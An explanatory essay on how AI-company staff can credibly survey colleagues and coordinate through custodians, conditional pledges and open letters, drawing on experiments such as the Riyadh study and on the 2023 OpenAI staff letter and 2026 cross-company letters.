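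The calculation uses what staff think of the publisher, so an honest management that its staff distrust still gets only 37.5 per cent. Its figure also has the least effect on the people management most wants to reassure. Someone who starts 80 per cent sure that most colleagues are worried would still be 71 per cent sure after seeing management's figure, but only 17 per cent sure after seeing the custodian's.

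If the 60 per cent reflects a suspicion that these particular executives hide bad results, publishing one bad result should weaken that suspicion, and staff will then give more weight to a good result the following year. But management could publish a mildly bad result just to gain this trust, so staff shouldn't take one such result as proof that management is candid.

### Taking choices away from the publisher

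Management can get to something like that 60 per cent without lying. Suppose it asks five questions about safety and puts the most reassuring result in the headline. If each question has a 20 per cent chance of producing a reassuring result even though most staff are worried, and the answers are unrelated, the chance that at least one result is reassuring is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Answers to similar questions tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance, but management can raise it again by choosing when to publish and which earlier survey to compare with.

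Promising to be fair won't help much, since a slanting management would make the same promise. The publisher has to give up the choices that would let it slant the result:

- **Questions.** Publish the exact wording, the definition of "staff" and the choice of headline question before anyone answers.
- **Date.** Name the publication day in advance, so that nobody can wait for a quieter week or for the launch to be over.
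- **Data.** Have the custodian collect the answers and keep them, and give management the results at the same moment as everyone else. On the day the survey closes, the custodian can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the data file, which would expose any later alteration.
- **Response rate.** Print it beside every percentage, so that readers can see how many staff didn't answer.
- **Teams.** Show the figures for each team large enough to protect its members.
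- **Unfavourable results.** Publish every question in the original order, including the ones that embarrass management and the ones that embarrass its critics.

Staff can also use the team figures to check the survey. An employee can't judge whether 45 per cent is right for a company of 2,000 people, but she has a fair idea of what the 30 people on her own team think. If the figure for her team is wildly wrong, she will doubt the rest.

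If the company pays the custodian year by year and can drop it after a bad result, the custodian is also under pressure to make the results look good, and staff have reason to estimate its misreporting rate at well above 5 per cent. The company could remove most of that pressure by contracting for several surveys, paying in advance and letting a staff committee veto the choice of custodian.

### What staff can infer from silence

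Management may decide to publish nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that this shouldn't work, an argument now known as unravelling.

Suppose staff know that management has a survey result and can't falsify it. The share of worried staff is 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, each equally likely, and management wants staff to think it is as low as possible. If staff took silence to mean the average, 50 per cent, a management with a result of 10 or 30 would publish to look better than that. Silence would then mean 50, 70 or 90, which average 70, so a management with 50 would publish too. That would leave 70 and 90, which average 80, so a management with 70 would also publish. Only a management with a result of 90 per cent has nothing to gain by publishing, so staff should read silence as the worst possible result.

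The argument depends on staff being sure that a result exists. In the simpler case, most staff either are or aren't worried, and each is 50 per cent likely. Suppose a management with good news publishes it and one with bad news keeps quiet. If there is also an even chance that the survey collapsed and produced nothing, silence raises the staff's estimate of the chance that most of them are worried to 67 per cent, not 100. A management that wants to bury a result therefore benefits from leaving it unclear whether the survey was finished. Announcing the date and the number of replies in advance removes this excuse.

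People also have to infer that withheld results are bad, and many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to show information to another. Players disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what was withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses. Staff rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what an unpublished survey contained. Management can therefore benefit from withholding bad results, especially the first time.

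What a publisher's silence suggests about its survey results depends on its motive. The AI Whistleblower Initiative would gain from an alarming finding, so a sceptic might take the wait for its results to mean that the answers were less alarming than it hoped. Analysing and checking a survey also takes months, so the delay is very weak evidence of anything.

Similarly, refusing to use a custodian is a sign that management expects bad results, but only a mild one. A management that expects good results has the most to gain from a custodian, since using one could bring the staff's estimate down to 5 per cent instead of 37.5. But a company may also refuse because it fears leaks to rivals or a lawsuit that quotes the results.

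### Telling each person and telling everyone

Suppose the custodian sends each of 2,000 employees a personal link to a page showing that 60 per cent of staff want a delay. This can correct each reader's guess about what her colleagues want, but it can't make the figure common knowledge, as showing it at a company-wide meeting would.

Private feedback may be enough for an action that doesn't depend on others joining in, such as sending the board an anonymous question. An employee who wants to object openly alongside 50 others needs the meeting.

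Even a manager who privately agrees with a critic may reprimand her because he thinks his superiors and fellow managers would expect him to. If he learns privately that 60 per cent of staff agree with her, he still doesn't know whether the other managers know this. After a public announcement, he can be fairly sure they know her view is common.

Announcing a figure publicly carries more risk. If staff don't trust the survey, a public meeting also makes their distrust common knowledge, because they may see each other react with disbelief. A figure shown to 2,000 people will probably reach the press the same day, which gives management another reason to want it softened. The questions and the date therefore need to be fixed before anyone knows the answers.

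### The experiment in Riyadh

The clearest evidence that correcting beliefs about others can change behaviour comes from outside AI. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh in October 2017, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29 in his session.

Every other chair faced the back of the room so that nobody could see his neighbour's phone. Each man said anonymously whether he thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the session agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. Of the men, 87 per cent agreed, but the average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent guessed too low.

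Half the men, chosen at random, then saw charts on their phones of how the men in their own session had answered. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, a survey company telephoned the men to ask what had happened since, and 381 gave usable replies.

| Outcome | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
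| Signed his wife up, on the day | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The rise in sign-ups came from men who had guessed right or too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21.4 to 33.5 per cent. The later results rely on husbands' reports by telephone, and some involve small numbers. The rise in interviews, for example, is a difference between 2 wives and 11. The difference in employment, 14 wives against 18, could easily be chance, and the researchers said their sample was too small to detect a change there.

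Seeing the charts also had a lasting effect on the men's guesses about their neighbours. Men who had seen the charts guessed that 57 per cent of people in their neighbourhood would agree with the statement, while the other men guessed 44 per cent. Even 57 per cent is far below the level of support in the sessions.

The researchers checked whether men had just given the answer they thought respectable. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82 per cent agreed with the statement when asked directly. To hide individual views, the researchers asked half the sample only how many statements on a list they agreed with. This method gave an estimate of 80 per cent, so the support seems to have been real.

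The two job-search measures rose clearly, but the outcome that neighbours could easily see, women leaving for work every morning, did not. That is discouraging for anyone hoping that a survey will produce open protest. A second experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues is more encouraging. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day's work telephoning from home and, for 20 per cent more pay, a day interviewing people in shopping malls. Telling some of them the national figure of 82 per cent raised the share choosing the malls by 15 percentage points, from 18 per cent, and the share who turned up there by 11 points, from 15 per cent. So people will also do something visible after such a correction, at least for one day in a job that somebody else has arranged.

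### Student drinking

Psychologists had tried a similar correction on students two decades earlier. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students said they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student. They couldn't all be less comfortable than average, so many had misjudged their peers. Over time, the men's own attitudes moved towards the view they wrongly attributed to everyone else. If staff at AI developers do the same, a worried employee who believes she is alone may eventually stop worrying, and a later survey would correctly record that she isn't worried.

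In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) tested whether telling students about their misperception of one another would change how much they drank. New students joined discussion groups with the people they lived among. In some groups, an older student described the misperception and asked why people misjudge one another. In the others, students discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students who had heard about the misperception reported having 3.1 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others.

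The evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. The result was barely statistically significant and came from about 140 of the 452 participants, because the researchers stopped collecting data when the student newspaper wrote about the project. The analysis also treated students as independent of one another, although people who live together tend to drink together. The study had no comparison group without a discussion, so it can't rule out that the responsible-decisions talk made some students drink more.

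By the follow-up, students in both kinds of group had lowered their estimates of the average student's comfort with drinking by similar amounts, so remembering a corrected figure can't explain the difference in drinking. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that the discussion had weakened the pressure to conform. Students who feared disapproval drank in line with what they thought others approved of, but only in the groups that hadn't heard about the misperception. If this is right, a meeting where employees discuss the survey might affect behavior more than the number itself. But the students who were told about the misperception heard the finding and discussed it at the same time, so the study can't separate the two effects.

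Neither experiment compares private feedback with a public announcement, since the Riyadh men saw charts on their own phones and the Princeton students all heard the finding in groups. The nearest comparison is the Oaxaca soap opera, which villagers heard either together or at home, but that was a drama, not a survey result. A developer with several offices could compare the two methods by announcing the figure at meetings in some offices and sending it privately to staff in the rest.

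### When a correction changes little

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers on what people believe about one another. Accurate information usually improved people's guesses. In about 40 per cent of the studies that measured the change, people moved at least halfway to the truth, and they did not overshoot in any of those studies.

Behaviour was harder to change. Bursztyn and Yang compared studies by their persuasion rate, roughly the share of people not already doing something who start doing it because of the information. About a third of the studies had rates above 10 per cent, and nearly all of those measured behaviour straight away. Many that waited found rates close to zero. By the same formula, the persuasion rate in Riyadh was about 11 per cent for sign-ups and about 2 per cent for employment a few months later. The studies that measured behaviour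 early often covered different subjects from those that waited, so time alone may not explain the gap. Even so, an organiser shouldn't treat a burst of interest in the week after publication as a lasting change.

Universities based publicity campaigns on the idea behind the Princeton study, and some of these failed. *A Close Look at Why One Social Norms Campaign Did Not Reduce Student Drinking* examines one that did. The Bayesian example suggests a possible reason. Students have reason to discount a poster saying that most students drink moderately, because it comes from a university that wants them to drink moderately. Staff discount a reassuring figure from management in much the same way.

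A correction can also have the reverse effect on some people. In an experiment reported by Wesley Schultz and colleagues in 2007, Californian households learnt how much electricity their neighbours used on average, and those that had been using less than the average began to use more. Adding a smiling face to signal approval of their low use prevented the increase. Bursztyn and Yang found little sign of this effect in the average results of the studies they reviewed, but some groups could have moved the other way without it showing in the average.

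### When concern is rarer than activists thought

Activists at an AI developer are probably more likely than most staff to overestimate how many colleagues share their view. Bursztyn and Yang found that people tend to assume members of their own group think as they do. In Riyadh, men who supported women working guessed that about 19 of the other 29 men supported it, while men who opposed it guessed about 13. An activist who spends her lunch breaks with other worried people is probably even more likely to guess too high.

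Suppose she expects 60 per cent of staff to want a delay, and the survey finds 15 per cent. The nearest evidence on what would happen next is again from Riyadh, where 126 men had overestimated how many of their neighbours agreed with them. Of those who were then told the true figure, 28.2 per cent signed their wives up, compared with 30.9 per cent of those who weren't told. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to show that such news is harmless. A man told that 87 per cent of his neighbours agree with him also has much less reason to be disappointed than she does.

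Some people would find 15 per cent encouraging. An employee who thought that only she and a few friends held her view would learn that 300 of 2,000 colleagues share it. The effect of publishing therefore depends on what people had guessed beforehand, which is another reason to ask them to guess.

The custodian still has to publish the 15 per cent figure, because staff would have no reason to believe its alarming figures if it withheld the reassuring ones. Activists had planned to reveal an agreement among staff that turns out not to exist, so they now have to persuade colleagues that the risk is real. They can also no longer fairly claim to speak for the staff.

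The result doesn't show that the minority is wrong about the models. Suppose 120 of the 300 work in a 200-person group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Then 60 per cent of the testers want a delay, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. The testers know the most about the question, so management would be foolish to quote the 15 per cent and ignore them. If the figures for each team are published, management can't do this without staff noticing.

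### How far Riyadh resembles an AI developer

Like the men in Riyadh, employees of an AI developer know many of the people in the survey and care what they think. A survey can also give them figures for their own colleagues, as the charts did for each session. The men had good reason to believe the charts, since they had answered the same question minutes earlier and the researchers had no obvious stake in the result. A custodian could give employees nearly as good a reason to believe the survey results.

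The size of the initial mistake may differ at AI developers. In a later survey of 703 Saudi men, Bursztyn and colleagues found that those who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for those who discussed it very often. People at AI developers seem to talk about safety a great deal, at least among friends, so many of them may already guess their own team's views fairly well. Their guesses may be less accurate for teams they never meet, or for narrower questions that people avoid, such as whether they trust the chief executive. If a developer's survey shows that staff already guessed accurately, publishing the result won't reveal any support they didn't know about.

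The biggest difference is in what people had to do. A man in Riyadh gave up a $5 gift card and typed his wife's contact details into his own phone, where nobody else could see. He could change his mind the next day, and the service would work for his wife even if no other man in the room signed up. An AI researcher who openly asks for a training run to stop does so in front of the people who decide her promotion, and may risk shares worth far more than $5. She can't easily withdraw the request, and if she is the only one to ask, the run will probably go ahead.

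The Riyadh result is therefore a better guide to small, private steps at a developer, such as sending the board an anonymous question or reading a colleague's critique of the launch plan. A believable survey might well lead to more of these steps within a week. The result gives much less reason to expect the same staff to sign an objection.

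## Conditional pledges and whether colleagues will keep them

A researcher who would object to a launch alongside 300 colleagues, but not alongside three, has no safe way to go first. A conditional pledge lets her promise to act only if a stated number of others make the same promise. It might read: "I will do no work on training new models for three months if at least 400 researchers here, including me, sign this by 1 March." The required number, here 400, is the trigger. If only 399 people have signed by the deadline, none of them has to do anything.

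An ordinary open letter has no such condition. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but promised nothing about their own work. One of them, John Schulman, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A conditional pledge is meant to establish common knowledge of how many people will act, which is harder.

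### From the first signature to the trigger

A pledge of this kind could run as follows:

1. The organisers fix the wording, which covers who may sign, what signers will do and for how long, the trigger and the deadline. "Stop dangerous work" is too vague, because some signers would carry on with projects that others had dropped.
2. An outside custodian, such as a university or a law firm, collects the names and keeps them secret.
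3. Each signer proves to the custodian that she works at the company.
4. The custodian publishes a running count without names.
5. Signers may withdraw at any time before the trigger, and must do so if they leave the company.
6. If the count reaches the trigger, the custodian publishes all the names at once, and the stoppage begins on a date set out in the pledge.

The custodian must eventually know who signed, so the sealed envelopes that can keep a survey anonymous won't work here. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic's *Information Escrows* (2012) studies arrangements of this kind, in which a third party holds sensitive information and releases it only under agreed conditions. To guard against a dishonest or careless custodian, signers' devices could encrypt the names so that at least four of seven keyholders must cooperate to read them. No keyholder could then leak the list alone, and a court order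 against one of them wouldn't be enough to open it.

Some people will want to withdraw just before a pledge takes effect. If the threshold is 400 signatures, signing feels hypothetical when the count is 40 and real when it is 390. Organisers could give everyone three days to confirm once the count reaches 400, and publish the names only if 400 people do. Some frightened signers would drop out, and the pledge might fail. But the names would still be secret, which is much better for the other signers than discovering on the first morning that half their colleagues have gone to work.

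### What signing costs when nothing happens

Signing carries little risk until enough people sign to trigger the pledge, because management sees no names and nobody stops work before then. A researcher who would act only if 399 others joined her can therefore sign on the first day. In Granovetter's model, she would have to wait until she saw 399 others acting, and they might be waiting too.

The remaining risk for signers is mostly that the list leaks. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in shares if the company dismissed her, and expects a 20 per cent chance of dismissal if her name gets out. With a 1 per cent chance of a leak, signing costs her $4,000 on average. With a 10 per cent chance it costs her $40,000, and she may well wait to see whether others sign first. The chance of dismissal also depends on how many names are on the list. A company can dismiss 12 people more easily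 than 390, so early signers still have the most to fear from a leak, even though a conditional pledge makes going first less dangerous.

The employer may also find out without any leak. Bansal (2026) reported in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that Meta had told staff it would track their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. That data could show who had opened a pledge website at work. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, claims that companies investigating a leak check how often each employee opened the leaked document, on the theory that someone agonising over it reads it more than most. Signers should therefore keep the pledge off work devices, office networks and company chat.

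On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information (Curi 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the accusations now seem to be false. Either way, a researcher who has read about the case will probably put her own chance of dismissal higher than she did in September.

### Assurance contracts and Tabarrok's bonus

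Economists call a conditional pledge of money an assurance contract. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, backers pay only if a project reaches its target by the deadline, so nobody loses money on a project that too few people backed.

Refunding contributions when a group falls short removes the fear of contributing in vain, but people may still be tempted to let others pay. *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) tested these two motives separately in groups of seven strangers. Each person had $5 to keep or give up, and if enough people gave, everyone in the group received $10, including those who had kept their $5. Between half and two thirds of people contributed. Promising refunds if the group fell short raised that share only a little. When the rules instead took $5 from anyone who had held back in a successful group, about nine in ten contributed.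 In these groups, the temptation to let others pay mattered more than the fear of wasting $5.

An AI researcher risks far more than $5, so fear probably matters more to her. But she will still be tempted to keep working if she is sure that 400 colleagues will stop without her, because she can then keep her salary and still get the delay she wants.

In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) proposed paying signers if the target is missed. Suppose a project is worth $150 to each of ten people and goes ahead only if all ten agree to pay $100. The organiser also promises $5 to everyone who signs if the project fails. If somebody else refuses, a person who signed gets $5 instead of nothing. If the other nine sign, she gains $50 by signing, because her signature completes the ten. Signing is better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant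 strategy.

That result weakens if the project needs only eight of the ten. A person who expects eight others to sign gains $150 by staying out but only $50 by signing. The bonus still keeps everyone from holding out because nobody else has signed, since anyone could then earn $5 by signing. Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021) that such bonuses made laboratory crowdfunding projects more likely to reach their targets.

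A donor could afford to do the same for a work stoppage. With a trigger of 400 and a bonus of $1,000, a failed pledge would cost at most $399,000. But Kickstarter can charge a backer's card, whereas nobody can force a researcher to stop work. Someone who never meant to stop could sign, collect $1,000 if the pledge failed and break her promise if it didn't. The bonus would therefore attract more signatures but make each one less believable. Organisers would do better to spend the money on rent or legal fees for people who actually stop work. Even that has limits, because competition for elite researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi.

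### A pledge among 1,000 researchers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers. Fifty would stop work even if nobody else did. Another 100 would join if at least 100 people were acting, and another 250 would join if at least 150 were. The remaining 600 wouldn't join at all.

If people act one by one, the 50 walk out and nobody follows, because the next 100 will join only once they see 100 people outside. The stoppage stalls at 5 per cent of the researchers even though 40 per cent were willing to take part. A pledge that takes effect at 400 signatures can bring in all 400, because each signer knows she is bound only if 399 others make the same promise, which is more people than any of them required.

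This assumes that everyone who signs will stop work. The trigger depends on the number of signatures, but researchers care about how many colleagues will stop work with them. They therefore care about follow-through, the share of signatories who keep their pledge.

Suppose researchers expect 60 per cent of signers to follow through. They then expect 240 of the 400 to act, which is more than the 150 that the largest group requires, so the plan holds. If they expect 30 per cent, that is only 120 people, so the 250 in the largest group drop out. Researchers would then expect only 45 of the remaining 150 to act, so the group of 100 drops out too, leaving the original 50. The plan holds only if researchers expect at least 37.5 per cent of signers, or 150 out of 400, to follow through.

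The people who drop out may refuse to sign, in which case the pledge stays below 400 signatures and the names stay secret. Or they may sign without meaning to act, in which case the pledge triggers and then fails publicly. This is far worse for the 50, because management now has their names.

Researchers in this example apply the 30 per cent figure to everyone because they can't tell the 50 committed signers from the rest. If they knew that those 50 would certainly act, and that 30 per cent of the other 350 would, they would expect 155 people, which is just enough. A few respected colleagues could therefore make an otherwise failing pledge succeed by saying openly that they will stop work regardless of what others do, although they would give up the protection of secrecy.

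The choice of trigger also matters. A trigger of 150 looks easier to reach, and if all 150 signers acted, the other 250 would see them and join. But if even one signer stayed at work, the group of 250 would not join, and if more than 50 stayed, the group of 100 would drop out as well. A trigger of 401 would never be reached. Answers to the survey question about how many colleagues would have to sign first can help organisers choose a trigger, but they are likely to be optimistic, so the trigger should probably be lower than they suggest.

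An average can also hide a serious risk. Suppose researchers expect 40 per cent follow-through because they think 70 per cent of signers will act if management stays calm, 10 per cent will if it threatens dismissals, and each is equally likely. The average is above the 37.5 per cent needed, but there is an even chance that only 40 people will stop work. One remedy is to divide the stoppage into stages. All signers could stop for one day, and the pledge would bind them for the remaining three months only if at least 150 had done so. Each person would then risk a day's absence to learn whether enough colleagues would keep their pledges.

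### Do people keep their promises?

In laboratory games, promises make people more cooperative even when nothing enforces them. In *Promises and Partnership*, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) paired strangers and let one of them trust the other with a decision that affected both their earnings. The trusted player could give up some money to benefit the partner or keep it, and the partner couldn't always tell which the player had done. The share of trusted players who were generous was 44 per cent without messages and 67 per cent when they could first send a note, which many used to make a promise.

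In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg let pairs exchange messages, then moved some players to a new partner. Players who had made a promise were generous 73 per cent of the time to the person they had promised, but 54 per cent of the time to a new partner who had received a similar promise from someone else. They seemed to care more about keeping their own word than about disappointing someone who expected kindness. This suggests a researcher may keep a promise to five named teammates more reliably than one made to a website, so organisers could ask people to sign in small groups.

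In the experiments closest to a pledge, reported in *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation* (1988), John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes let groups discuss whether to give up money for the benefit of others. About 84 per cent of people contributed in groups where every member had promised to, compared with about 58 per cent in the other groups. The promises may not explain the whole difference, because groups where everyone promised may have been more cooperative to begin with. In the other groups, people who had promised were no more likely to contribute than those who hadn't, which is discouraging for a pledge that 400 of 1,000 researchers sign.

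The stakes in these games were a few dollars. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2010) studied larger sums in *Promises and Cooperation*, using a television show in which two finalists each chose whether to share a prize or try to take it all. Players who volunteered a promise to share were about 50 percentage points more likely to share than those who didn't. When players promised because the presenter asked them to, the promise didn't predict whether they would share. Players weren't randomly assigned to make promises, so generous people may have been more likely to volunteer them. Even so, a pledge that employees sign unprompted is probably a better sign of what they'll do than one they sign because a colleague asked.

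Fewer people followed through on a real conditional pledge than in the laboratory studies. The Free State Project, which began in 2001, asked American libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature, which came in February 2016. By 2022, after the deadline, the project counted a little over 6,000 people as having moved, or about 31 per cent. The true rate was lower if some of them joined after the 20,000th signature, as they may have. Moving house is a lot to ask, and some signers had waited more than ten years, long enough to marry or take a new job. A pledge at an AI developer would run for months, which should make people more likely to keep it. But 31 per cent would be too low in the example of 1,000 researchers, and although the laboratory figures are comfortably high enough, they come from people who were risking almost nothing.

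AI company staff have also signed many statements that required little of them. The Irish Times reported that during the arguments of September 2026, some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. A colleague judging whether others will keep a pledge has reason to give less weight to signatures from people who sign everything.

### The proposal of May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, applies the idea to the whole industry. It proposes that researchers promise to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier developer sign. They could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out without authorisation, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. The author had in mind the biologists who agreed to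 stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

Employees would first answer a survey about whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what prevents them. The organisers would go further only if enough employees supported some version. They would then build a secure website, check where signers worked and publish a count for each company. Each count would appear under a label instead of the company's name, as in "Org. A: 27". This protects signers at companies where few people sign, but an OpenAI researcher couldn't tell how many of her own colleagues had signed, which is probably the number she cares about most.

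Requiring *N* signers at each company addresses the worry that a rival would continue anyway, but it also lets the most reluctant workforce block everyone else. The author lists seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of reaching *N*, the chance of all seven doing so would be 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent. Without the two Chinese companies, it would be 33 per cent. Progress at one company would probably encourage staff at the others, so the real chances may be higher, but each additional company still makes the trigger harder to reach.

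The author acknowledged several unsolved problems. Verification is the hardest, because every method of proving employment risks alerting the employer, and the author saw no entirely safe way to check a work email address. The survey would probably also need an institution with an ethics board. Many researchers in the United States depend on their employers for visas. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job has 60 days to find another sponsor, so if she were fired on the first day of a three-month stoppage, she would run out of time before it ended. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. The author wondered whether Western staff would take part if the pledge left out the Chinese companies, and didn't offer to organise it.

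Another problem, raised by a commenter, is that the second-tier developers are close behind. The commenter cited the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In May the leading model scored 160, Meta's best scored 155 and xAI's 154, and the leaders were gaining about 13.6 points a year. The commenter estimated that the followers were two to five months behind and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. Even a three-month pause by the leaders alone would let Meta close most of the gap, gaining about 3.4 points if it matched the leaders' earlier pace. The author accepted that the gap was small and replied that the pledge already included Meta and xAI. That is a fair reply if their staff sign, but it makes the plan depend on the companies where the organisers may have the fewest supporters.

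The commenter also suspected that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers. The author thought companies still needed their researchers but agreed that the period in which a walkout could matter might be closing. The think tank Brookings similarly argues that company leaders control training budgets and can replace people who resign. But the Astral Codex Ten essay argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate. If so, a trigger based only on the number of signatures uses the wrong measure, because twelve signatures that include people from the team running the next training job might delay it more than four hundred that include none.

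The essay also describes a smaller arrangement that needs no website. Suppose OpenAI's executives tell staff to adopt a model design that is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise use it first. A staff group at OpenAI could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether its members would strike if their company tried. If they would, each group can refuse on the condition that the other does. Two groups whose members know one another can judge whether the other will keep its pledge much better than strangers at seven companies can. However, the arrangement wouldn't bind Meta or DeepSeek, and the essay says its legality may be borderline.

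### OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023

Staff at an AI company have once threatened to leave en masse, and the threat worked within days. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday morning, about 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. More than 700 had signed by the end of that day, and eventually about 95 per cent of staff did. They included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had taken part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return with a new board, which kept only one of the directors who had removed him.

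The letter had no formal trigger, but the rising number of signatures gave staff some of the same protection. Each new signer could see that hundreds of colleagues had already joined, so there was little risk of being left alone. Microsoft removed most of the remaining risk. According to the letter, the company had assured staff that there were jobs for all of them, and one of its executives said publicly that it would match their pay.

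A demand for more safety would have almost none of the advantages that the OpenAI staff letter had. The letter supported the chief executive, so signers were pleasing the person who would run the company if they won. Refusing to sign may have been riskier than signing, and some people may have signed for that reason. Staff also had a financial reason to sign, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have put that sale in doubt. Demanding a three-month halt in training would set staff against the chief executive, and the halt might lower the value of their shares.

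Microsoft's offer gave the signers somewhere to continue the same work, but a similar offer from a rival would be less useful for a safety pledge. If Meta hired 400 OpenAI researchers who had stopped training models for safety reasons, they would keep their incomes, but the dangerous work might continue at Meta. People making a safety pledge need money or jobs that don't depend on advancing AI capabilities, and these are much scarcer.

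The episode also doesn't show whether signers would have followed through, because the board gave way before anyone had to resign. The letter said only that signers "may choose to resign", and Business Insider later reported that many employees had been very reluctant to work for Microsoft. The board couldn't tell whether 700 people would leave or 200, and losing even 200 would have been disastrous. Such a threat can succeed even if many signers wouldn't follow through, as long as the other side considers it too risky to test, but management facing a three-month stoppage might decide to take that risk.

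### If the pledge never reaches its trigger

A conditional pledge that attracts too few signatures could leave worried staff worse off than if they had never tried. Suppose management thinks it equally likely that about 50 or about 400 researchers would stop work, and has been careful because it can't rule out 400. If the public count of signatures then stays at 60 for six months, management would conclude that the lower estimate is right and that it has less reason to be careful. Colleagues would also conclude that few people would stop work, and some who would have joined a later protest would decide there is no point.

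The May proposal is more hopeful. Its author argues that even an unfilled pledge would show the public how many researchers will accept a personal cost, and that if few sign, governments would have evidence that the industry can't regulate itself. The first argument is sound if more people sign than expected, since 60 signatures would impress a management that had expected five. The second is weaker because a low count might mean that researchers were afraid, didn't trust the website or thought the risks acceptable, and a politician who opposed regulation would choose the last explanation.

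Near misses are also unlikely. Ethan Mollick, in *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (2014), found that failed Kickstarter projects had raised only about 10 per cent of their targets on average, while successful ones mostly passed theirs by small margins. People like to join something that seems to be working. If pledges behave the same way, a failed pledge with a trigger of 400 is more likely to end with 40 names than with 350.

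The custodian could avoid some of this embarrassment by hiding the count and announcing only whether the pledge had reached its trigger by the deadline. Nobody else would know whether a failed pledge had 40 signatures or 399. But signers would then get no warning that they were about to have to stop work, and people who might have joined at 300 signatures would never know the pledge had got that far. As a compromise, the custodian could publish the count only once it passes a level fixed in advance, such as 200. Until then, staff could infer that the count was below 200, but management couldn't tell whether it was 20 or 190.

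The best protection is to run a confidential survey first and drop the plan if too few people would sign. If only 60 would, the organisers can ask for something smaller, such as a week's pause or an outside review of one launch. More people may agree to that, and they are more likely to keep the promise. If the survey is published, management would still learn that few people were ready to stop work, but nobody would have put their name on a list.

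## Open letters signed across companies in 2026

Signing an open letter requires less of staff than making a conditional pledge. Staff at rival AI companies jointly signed two large open letters in 2026. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to refuse demands from the Pentagon. In July, employees of nearly a dozen companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI research. More people, including several executives, signed the July letter, but it contained no demands for their employers.

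### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The February letter grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which would not allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Staff at those two companies urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to permit either use, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported.

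The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. An OpenAI executive who expects Google to accept the terms has little reason to refuse them, since refusing would lose the contract without preventing the use. The signers wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They were trying to create common knowledge across two companies. The plan's weakness was that engineers don't sign contracts, so OpenAI's executives could know that hundreds of Google engineers objected and still expect Google's executives to accept the terms.

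The organisers were unaffiliated, according to Axios. Signers had to be current employees, and some stayed anonymous in public, as Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) noted. Those who did presumably still trusted the organisers with evidence of where they worked.

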